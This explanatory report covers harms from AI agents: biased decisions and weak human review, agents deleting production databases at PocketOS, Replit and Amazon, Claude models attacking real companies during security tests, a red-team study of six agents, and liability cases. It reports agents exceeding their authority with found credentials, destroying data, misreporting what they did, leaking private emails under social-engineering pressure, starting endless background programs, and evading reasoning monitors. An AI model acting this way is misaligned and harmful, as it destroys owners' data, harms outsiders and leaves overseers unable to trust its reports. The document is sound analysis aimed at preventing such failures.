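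In an exploratory test, Betley and colleagues also found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. A refund agent with such a bias might search three systems for one customer's missing order and only one for another's. It would then truthfully tell the second customer that it couldn't find the order.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

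Experiments suggest that people who review biased recommendations often follow them, yet many frameworks rely on a reviewer to catch the bias. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that employers use in recruitment.

Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates for a job within four minutes. Four candidates had suitable work histories. Two of these were White and two were from one other racial group. The researchers controlled how strongly a simulated AI favoured either group. The table shows their statistical model's estimates for high-status jobs.

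| AI recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Reviewers who chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Reviewers resisted only the most extreme bias, and only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted their choices towards them. Most participants had little or no hiring experience, and no real job depended on their choices, so professionals making real hiring decisions might resist the bias more.

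Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Some received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others received advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants followed the two AIs about equally often.

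These professionals chose the applicant the AI clearly favoured only about 55% of the time. That was still enough to change the outcome, as they favoured women without AI and men with the discriminatory AI. They also overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, so human review can introduce bias as well as fail to remove it.

The most encouraging evidence comes from 58,765 real recruitment tasks at Jobindex, a Danish job portal whose search results hide names, photographs and gender. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the rates at which women and men with CVs online reached each stage. When recruiters used the AI's list, the ratio of women's rate to men's was 0.71 for the list's top candidates, 0.79 for those the recruiters contacted from it, and 0.88 for those they then found through their own searches. For all candidates contacted in these tasks,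 the ratio was 0.85, compared with 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list.

The recruiters therefore reduced the gap but did not close it. The comparison with tasks where they ignored the list is less reliable, because they chose when to use it and may have used it for different kinds of job. The ratios also cover everyone with a CV online, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the work that men and women sought.

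Jobindex's recruiters could search beyond the AI's list and viewed an average of 106 CVs per job, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had four minutes to consider five candidates. This suggests that review works better when the reviewer looks for evidence independently. At the shop, a clerk checking refusals could read the complaint and decide before seeing the agent's answer.

### Controls for a harm spread over many decisions

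Suppose the agent handles 1,000 valid complaints from each of two groups and wrongly refuses 50 from the first and 80 from the second. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Nothing distinguishes the 30 extra refusals from the second group's other 50, so software that examines one refusal at a time can't detect the pattern. The category IMDA calls biased actions therefore needs a different kind of control from its category of unauthorised actions, which a refund limit can stop.

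The shop should start with paired tests before release, using the agent's real instructions and tools and mixing the pairs with ordinary complaints. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications side by side, the models ranked them equally every time and usually recognised a fairness test. The researchers recommend testing several question formats and planting a known bias to check that the audit detects it. The shop could plant such a bias by making a test copy of the agent refuse one group slightly more often.

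If the tests reveal bias, telling the model to be fair may not remove it. Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal activity. They identified patterns that differed between, for example, Black and White names, and set them to a midpoint while the model ran. This kept gaps between groups below 2.5 percentage points in every test. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a shop renting a model over the internet usually lacks.

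Once the agent is in use, the shop should compare refusals, payment amounts, waiting times and requests for extra proof among customers with similar complaints, though it may not know their backgrounds. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names, using about 600,000 earlier records. The method covered 94.5% of people in a test and was almost always right about them. Inferring ethnicity is less reliable, and the shop should keep any such data away from the agent.

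Fixed criteria leave less room for a customer's name to affect the decision. The shop could list what a valid claim needs, such as a delivery date within the returns period and a photograph of the damage, and have ordinary software check the date. But a criterion can itself be a proxy for the customer's group. To test for this, the shop could rerun old cases without that criterion and see whether the gap between groups narrows.

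An appeal can correct an individual refusal if the clerk decides the case afresh. Appeals can't be the main safeguard, because a customer who doesn't know how the shop treated others has little reason to suspect discrimination. If monitoring uncovers an unjustified rule, staff should reopen every refusal that relied on it, even if the customer never complained.

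## Case reports of agents that went wrong

A case report reconstructs one real failure. It can reveal details a simulation leaves out, such as a forgotten password in an old file, and it shows that a particular harm can happen. It can't show how often the harm happens, because nobody writes up the many runs in which nothing went wrong. Published cases are also skewed toward failures that victims can trace to an agent. A founder who loses a database in nine seconds will publicize it, whereas a customer who never got a refund may not know that an agent handled the complaint. That probably explains why most of the best-known cases involve deletions, while omissions and discrimination hardly appear.

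### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A company called Railway hosted the database.

Two people with direct knowledge published accounts. PocketOS's founder wrote his about 30 hours after the deletion (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway's came after the recovery (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together they give this sequence:

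1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into mismatched login credentials.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which is the virtual disk that holds a database.
3. For that it needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
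4. The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request, which named the live volume.
5. Railway's software carried out the request immediately and without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.
7. Crane alerted Railway's managers within ten minutes. With no answer about recovery, PocketOS went back to the old copy.
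8. Railway later recovered the database, with all the data according to Abdelwahab.

Neither man establishes why the request named the live volume. The only explanation is in text the agent generated afterwards, according to which it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging.

The recovery came too late for Crane's customers. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of bookings made in the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild those bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

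### Conflicting versions

Reports of how much data PocketOS lost vary largely with when they were written. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that months of data were wiped out. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* adds that Crane later confirmed the data's recovery.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The outage figure looks like a misreading, because Crane wrote that 30 hours had passed without an answer about recovery, and by then his customers were already working from the old copy.

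The versions also differ on where the agent was working. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS was using it on live infrastructure rather than strictly in a test environment. Crane and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page both place the task in staging. Both descriptions are partly right, because the task belonged to staging but the agent could reach a token that gave access to the live system.

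Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for one project or for one environment within it, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. As he describes them, these tokens limit where a holder can act but not what the holder can do there. Only a separate scheme for outside apps has more detailed permissions. So a narrower token created to change the live service's web address might still have allowed its holder to delete that service's data.

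Crane cited Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and Railway also keeps disaster backups of every customer's data at another site. He doesn't say which copy his team restored. On the Saturday, Crane evidently didn't know he could count on any of these backups.

### Where the chain could have broken

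Crane says that Cursor's standard prompt and PocketOS's own project rules had both already warned the agent against destructive commands. The table lists measures that don't rely on the model to follow a rule.

| Link in the chain | Control that would have broken it | Who could have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose its own repair for a login problem | Approval step before any change outside the task | Cursor, PocketOS |
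| It found a token in an unrelated file | Sandbox limited to the task's files; tokens stored where the agent can't read them | PocketOS, Cursor |
| A token for web addresses could delete storage | Least privilege, with tokens limited to one kind of operation | Railway |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | Delay before a deletion becomes final | Railway |
| The backups went with the volume | Separate copy that the same token can't delete | PocketOS, Railway |
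| Nobody could tell Crane whether his data would return | Restoration that the companies have rehearsed | PocketOS, Railway |

The delay is the most useful of these because it works regardless of the reason for the request, and it protects against a tired engineer as well as an agent. Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to change their minds, but the programming interface that the agent used had no such window. A week after the incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48 hours for both. With the delay in place, the PocketOS database would still have gone offline, but Crane could have restored it that afternoon.

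Forty-eight hours is short for a small business, because a deletion at 5 pm on a Friday becomes final at 5 pm on Sunday, before staff who have the weekend off would notice. A 30-day holding area, like the one for the online shop's deleted records, would give them enough time.

Crane also wants confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would hardly stop an agent that already had to supply the volume's identifier to delete it. Email approval also fails if the agent can read the inbox. Approval by text message is safer, as long as the agent can't access the phone's messages.

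Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's computer. He writes that an agent can't go rogue with it, but that is true only if the agent has no other way to access Railway. The agent could still find an old token in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, and use it to bypass the fixed set of tools.

### Replit, Kiro and a disputed case

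Nine months earlier, an agent from Replit, a company whose software builds applications from written requests, had deleted a live database belonging to the venture capitalist Jason Lemkin. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reports that the deletion came on the ninth day of the project, after Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. By the agent's count, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

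Amazon disputes the role of AI in an outage at its cloud division. In December 2025, engineers there let an agent called Kiro change a system that customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the service was down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon says the outage affected only one service in one of its two regions in mainland China. It blames user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

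Both explanations can be true, because the agent chose a repair that involved the deletion and its permissions allowed it. The Decoder sees a tension between Amazon's claim of user error and the safeguards it added later, but this objection is weak because a second reviewer guards against a person's mistakes as well as an agent's.

| | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
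|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction beforehand | Written order to change nothing | Kiro asks for authorisation by default; no second person had to approve | Written rules against destructive commands |
| Why the agent could delete | An agent for development work could reach live data | It had the engineer's permissions | It found an account-wide token |
| Change afterwards | Automatic separation of development and live databases; one-click restoration | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems; staff training | 48-hour delay on deletions |

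In all three cases, an agent had enough access to a live system to delete it, and the companies responded mainly by changing permissions, approvals or recovery rather than the agent's instructions. The cases differ most in how the agent got that access. Amazon's engineers had let Kiro make changes, whereas nobody at PocketOS had given the agent the token it used. Limiting an agent's official permissions would have helped at Amazon, but PocketOS also needed to control which credentials the agent could find.

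The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that an AI agent erased the edited second season of the television series *The Challenge Sverige* in October 2026, after the production company Mastiff gave it access to a server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim but included a denial from the broadcaster, TV4. The incident may therefore not belong with these cases.

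TV4's account changed over a single day. The broadcaster first described the loss as a technical fault, and Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that TV4's own news department had carried the AI story. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that the programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted independently, which left open whether someone had been using one. Later that afternoon, TV4 said its investigation had found human error at Mastiff and no AI involvement. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that a backup had also failed and editors had to recut the season from the raw footage, which delayed the premiere into 2027.

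TV4 hasn't published its investigation, so outsiders can't check its finding. But the only evidence that an agent was involved is an anonymous claim that TV4 has contradicted, so anyone collecting cases of harm by agents should leave this one out or mark it as disputed. Because the backup failed, Mastiff would have lost the edited season whether a person or an agent deleted it.

### What a confession is worth

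Crane and Lemkin each asked their agent to explain the deletion. Crane's agent listed the rules it had violated, and he presented this list as an admission on the record. Lemkin's agent wrote "I panicked instead of thinking" and listed the orders it had ignored.

These explanations are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did. A language model writes an explanation, like any other text, by generating words that fit what came before, which in these cases was a log containing a deletion and a question about who was to blame. An apology that lists broken rules fits that context well, whatever process led to the deletion.

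Some parts of an agent's confession can be checked. Crane could confirm from his project files that the rules existed, and a complete log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. But nobody can confirm from a log that the agent "guessed", and nobody has shown that Replit's agent experienced panic, which is a human state.

Accepting an agent's confession without checking it can also hamper recovery. Replit's agent told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. An operator who believed such a claim might stop looking for a copy, although the hosting company is much more likely to know whether one exists. PocketOS got its data back after its backups had appeared to be gone.

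### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered three of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. At the time, the company said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude wrote.

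In each of these tests, which were online by mistake, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
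- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to outsiders and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

All four actions were wrong, and a mistaken view of the setting contributed to them, but the mistake varied. Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but assumed the exercise allowed an attack on it. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded it was a replica.

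Mistaken belief explains less about Mythos 5's behavior than about the other agents'. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but clearer evidence to the contrary didn't meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same tool results without the history, were much more likely to read them as coming from real systems. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it pursued the task recklessly.

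Rerunning a case from a chosen point with one thing changed is a much better way to investigate why an agent went wrong than asking it. An ordinary operator can do a simple version of this. If the refund agent pays the wrong Ms Park, the shop can repeat the complaint twenty times in a test copy of the system, then twenty more times with the other customer's record removed, and compare the results.

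The model's statements misled software as well as people. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. None of the four prompts specified which systems the model could attack. Clearer instructions might also have helped, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6 Astra. The shop could similarly isolate a test agent by giving it a login only for a pretend payment system. Then no money would move, even if someone wrongly told the agent that its customers were invented.

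Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none of comparable severity. This result doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary work, partly because the first stage of the scan flagged under 2% of the transcripts for a closer look at possible internet access. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and their task was to break into something. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The evaluation group METR is investigating all four incidents independently.

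A later Anthropic report described models making false claims to public authorities. Observator News reports that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website during test tasks. The Insider reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 false, incomplete visa applications through the State Department's site. The recipients had no part in the tests, and someone had to work out that the submissions were worthless.

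### Twenty researchers trying to break six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The team set up the agents in February 2026 with the freely available OpenClaw software, running four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own machine, lasting memory, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line.

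The paper presents eleven case studies in which agents failed, along with some unsuccessful attempts to make them fail, such as a request for help with forging an email's sender. The researchers wanted to show that the weaknesses exist, and said they did not try to estimate how often they occur. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting several people use one agent or giving strangers direct access to its chat channels. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a carefully configured agent would behave. They are still useful to an operator like the refund shop, whose agent has to deal with strangers all day.

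In the most destructive case, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash gave it a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, and as she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account. She agreed, and agreed again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the setup by hand and could still see the email in the mailbox on the provider's website.

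This episode includes a false claim and a destructive change that didn't achieve its aim. It also exposes a gap in approval steps, because Ash asked for consent twice but the person who gave it had no authority over the mailbox. An approval system has to check that someone has approved and that this person has the authority to do so. At the shop, a customer's "yes" can confirm which item she wants refunded, but it can't authorise a payment above $200.

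Another researcher obtained other people's emails from Ash. He complained that a message had gone missing, accused the agent of a privacy breach and said time was running out. Then he asked for a list of recent emails in a specific format. Ash sent him a file of 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails.

A separate test used an agent called Jarvis and a mailbox containing an invented owner's private details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis provided it, including the social security number, bank account and medical details. The refusal depended on the wording of the request, even though the information and the recipient were the same both times. A filter on outgoing messages could have caught the number, but it might have let the medical details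 through. Letting only the verified owner retrieve emails would have protected both.

The researchers also tried to trap agents in loops, with mixed results. They asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing was changing, and it stopped after about three minutes. They then asked it to write the time of each check into the same file it was monitoring. Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete. Finally, the researchers told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and always add a follow-up question. The two agents kept going for about an hour, designing a system for coordinating agents along the way, before ending the exchange themselves.

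The background programs are the more worrying result. Someone watching the chat would notice two agents talking for an hour, but a forgotten program can use up an owner's computing time for months. A time limit on every program an agent starts would contain the waste even if no one noticed it.

In one case that involved no attacker, the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. They first asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, then told it to answer only unread emails. Under that rule, the mail system keeps the record of finished work, so the record doesn't depend on the model's memory. But if the owner opens a message before the agent gets to it, it no longer counts as unread, and the agent may never reply.

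## Court and tribunal decisions

When an agent's mistake costs somebody money, a court can decide who has to pay. Its ruling covers one event and can't show how often such events happen, because few disputes reach a judge. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) makes this point about generative AI. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that lawsuits over hiring software are scarce probably in part because many applicants don't know employers use it. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, discuss two recent decisions showing that an employer can win a case without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

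### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced rate within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, didn't allow claims after travel.

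In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's inaccurate statement to a customer as negligent misrepresentation. The claimant must prove that the business owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the ordinary relationship between a seller and a consumer created a duty of care. He also found the reliance reasonable, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more accurate than another.

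Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Rivers described this as arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a phrase that accounts of the case often attribute to the airline. He called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website.

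The two flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement fares the chatbot had promised, so Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference of $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision is a weak precedent. In a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Hedley (2024) calls it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The airline also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it didn't produce and giving no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that could point to a clear term might do better. Still, Counsel, a magazine for barristers, says the case seems to be the only authority directly on the duty of care for a chatbot's statements, and notes that Rivers cited no authority for that duty.

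English lawyers have reached a similar view without a case to rely on. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to accidental harm by AI. The statement concludes that a business can't avoid responsibility for false information just because a chatbot produced it, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026). The statement doesn't bind judges, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the group's earlier statements.

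The online shop would be in Air Canada's position if its refund agent invented a 90-day returns period. A customer who kept an unwanted kettle for 60 days because of that promise would have lost the refund she could have had earlier. A customer who was told the same thing but never wanted to return the kettle would have lost nothing and so would have no damages to recover. A link to the real policy probably wouldn't protect the shop, since it didn't protect Air Canada. Displaying the policy itself beside the agent's answer should help more, because a customer who can see the correct rule has less reason to rely on a wrong one.

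### Can a software supplier be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used recruitment software from Workday. He says he was turned down for all of them, often within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

American laws against discrimination at work mainly bind employers, and Workday was not the company offering Mobley a job. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and the laws on age and disability have similar wording. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else under their control. Mobley argues that employers made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. In his theory, the legal agent is the company, which uses its software to do the work.

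In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims based on this theory to proceed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later summarised her reasoning in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). Mobley had alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria by rote. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) contrasts this with a company that merely provides a tool by supplying a database without any scoring.

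The theory is weakest on control. An employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor than an agent. Chang replies that the common law requires only a right of control, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract.

Workday's public defence may help Chang's argument here. The company told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control of the process. If that is true, it is harder to show that employers delegated decisions to Workday, but easier to show that they controlled whatever work the company did for them.

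California law gives the plaintiffs a more direct claim against Workday, because they wouldn't first have to prove a case against each employer. In June 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability had to depend on its customers' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a legal agent in California is liable for its own part in regulated activities such as screening applicants.

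### What the court has decided so far

No court has found that Workday's software discriminates. Lin has mostly ruled on which claims may go ahead, assuming the plaintiffs can prove the facts they allege.

| Issue | Allegation or argument | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Liability as a legal agent | Employers delegated screening to Workday | The claim may proceed (July 2024) |
| Intent | Workday discriminated deliberately | Dismissed (July 2024) |
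| Age claims as a group | One recommendation system put all applicants over forty at a disadvantage | Provisionally allowed (May 2025) |
| Unequal effects on older applicants | The federal age law protects applicants as well as employees | Accepted (March 2026) |
| California's law | Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters | The claims may proceed (June 2026) |
| Actual effect of the software | It disadvantages applicants by race, sex, age or disability | None yet |

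The May 2025 ruling applied a lenient standard. At that stage, a judge mainly asks whether the plaintiffs have plausibly alleged that the same policy affected them all. If they have, the only consequence is that other applicants receive a notice inviting them to join. Lin found that whether the system disadvantages people over forty has the same answer for every applicant, however much weight each employer gave to the recommendations. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates the fit between an applicant's skills and a job as strong, good, fair or low. Lin said that a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation, but did not set a cutoff.

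An appeals court could still reverse the ruling on older applicants. Workday argues that two federal appeals courts have held that the age law doesn't give applicants this protection, HR Dive reports. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers the argument weak because other courts have allowed such claims for years. In July 2026, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

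In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of applicants. By October, more than 15,000 people had joined the existing age claim. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the class action on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. Workday argues that customers set up the software differently and make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. If Lin breaks up the group, its members could still sue individually. She had not ruled on the age group by 12 November, and the hearing on the class action is due in March 2027.

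A hundred rejections don't prove discrimination, since each employer may have had a better candidate. The plaintiffs need a comparison of outcomes between groups, which an audit of the software would provide. The lawsuit may help them get it, because a court can order a company to hand over records that an outside researcher wouldn't see.

A win for Mobley wouldn't automatically make the supplier of a refund agent liable for biased refusals. The federal theory depends on the words "any agent" in employment laws, which don't cover a customer seeking a refund. She would need a consumer or civil rights law that covers sales, and she would probably sue the shop first.

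### When doing nothing breaks the law

Common law doesn't usually hold a bystander liable for failing to help. For example, a stranger who watches someone drown has no general duty to attempt a rescue. A claim over an omission must therefore first establish that the defendant had a duty to act.

A contract can create that duty. If the shop owes a customer $40 and its agent closes her complaint without paying, the shop has broken its agreement with her, and she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Some relationships also create duties, such as those between a hospital and its patients or an employer and its staff. Professionals owe their clients reasonable skill and care. Freshfields reports the UKJT's view that this duty may sometimes make a professional liable for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

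A person can also take on a duty by starting to help. Gringras's *Defensive AI* applies this rule to chatbots that answer medical questions, relying on section 323 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under that section, someone who undertakes to protect another person and does it carelessly is liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk or the harm came from relying on the help. In *Florence v. Goldberg*, a 1978 New York case, the police had provided a crossing guard so regularly that parents let their children walk to school alone. The court held the city liable after a car hit a child on a day when no guard came.

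The refund agent could create a similar duty. Suppose a customer reports that her kettle gives electric shocks, and the agent replies that it will alert the safety team but never does. She may therefore decide not to contact the manufacturer, and someone else in her home may be hurt. Her case would be much stronger than if the agent had said nothing. Section 323 covers only physical harm, so a customer who lost money because the agent ignored a fraud alert would need to rely on a contract or some other duty.

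Gringras argues that a chatbot breaches this duty when it recognises signs of serious illness but tells the patient that headaches are common. The patient feels reassured and doesn't see a doctor, so the incomplete answer leaves her worse off than no answer would have. He adds that some courts require proof only that the carelessness increased the risk, not that the patient would otherwise have recovered.

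No court has adopted this argument for an AI system's omissions, and Gringras's own experiment supports only part of it. *IatroBench* didn't measure whether patients then stayed away from doctors, and some of the omissions weren't reassuring. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give an alprazolam schedule but included a warning, so it is hard to argue that the response discouraged the patient from seeking care.

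Gringras is more persuasive about evidence. Disputes over what a doctor told a patient often depend on memory, whereas a chatbot leaves a transcript. He suggests that a court could also ask the model the same question while posing as a doctor, to see what it would have revealed. That would be less straightforward than he implies, because models can answer the same question differently each time and the company may have replaced the model before the trial. An agent's log would also help in the kettle case, because it would show the promise to alert the safety team and no message to them.

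### Who pays for a wrong payment or a lost database

If the agent sends Ms Lee's $40 refund to another customer with the same name, the shop still owes Ms Lee $40. The shop can usually reclaim money it paid by mistake, including a duplicate refund, but pursuing a customer for $40 may cost more than it recovers.

Whether the shop can pass a loss on to the agent's supplier depends first on their contract. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that the UKJT expects contract terms to remain the main way of settling disputes between companies that build, supply and use AI. If the agent erases the order table, which costs the shop $500,000, and a valid clause limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $6,000, the shop bears at least $494,000 of the loss. The shop should read that clause before giving the agent permission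 to delete anything.

People who have no contract with the operator usually have to prove negligence. For example, a company whose website slowed down under another firm's runaway price-monitoring agent would have to show that the operator owed it a duty of care and was careless, and that the carelessness caused a kind of loss the law compensates. A court might reasonably ask why the operator hadn't used a cheap, well-known control such as a rate limit or, in another case, why a shop had ignored the idempotency keys its payment service offered.

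Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* explains that a loss generally stays with whoever suffered it if nobody was at fault and no contract covers it. The UKJT also thinks that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee. Proving the cause can be difficult, because the claimant normally has to show that the loss wouldn't have happened without the defendant's conduct.

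Replacing an employee with an agent may make a victim's case harder. An employer is normally liable for a clerk's negligence at work, even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports the UKJT's position that this rule can't apply to an AI system, because it isn't a legal person. The victim would instead have to show that the business, or someone working for it, was careless in choosing, configuring or supervising the agent. But in *Moffatt*, Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care even though he had no evidence about how it built or tested the chatbot.

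### Defective products and destroyed data

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for certain kinds of harm caused by a defective product, even if it took all reasonable care. In England, this covers death, injury and damage to private property, and the UKJT thinks it would mainly apply to AI built into physical products, such as robots. A duplicate refund or a wiped order table would not be covered.

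The law is less settled in the United States. Gringras cites the 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product and let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward. The judge decided only whether the case could continue, and other courts may disagree.

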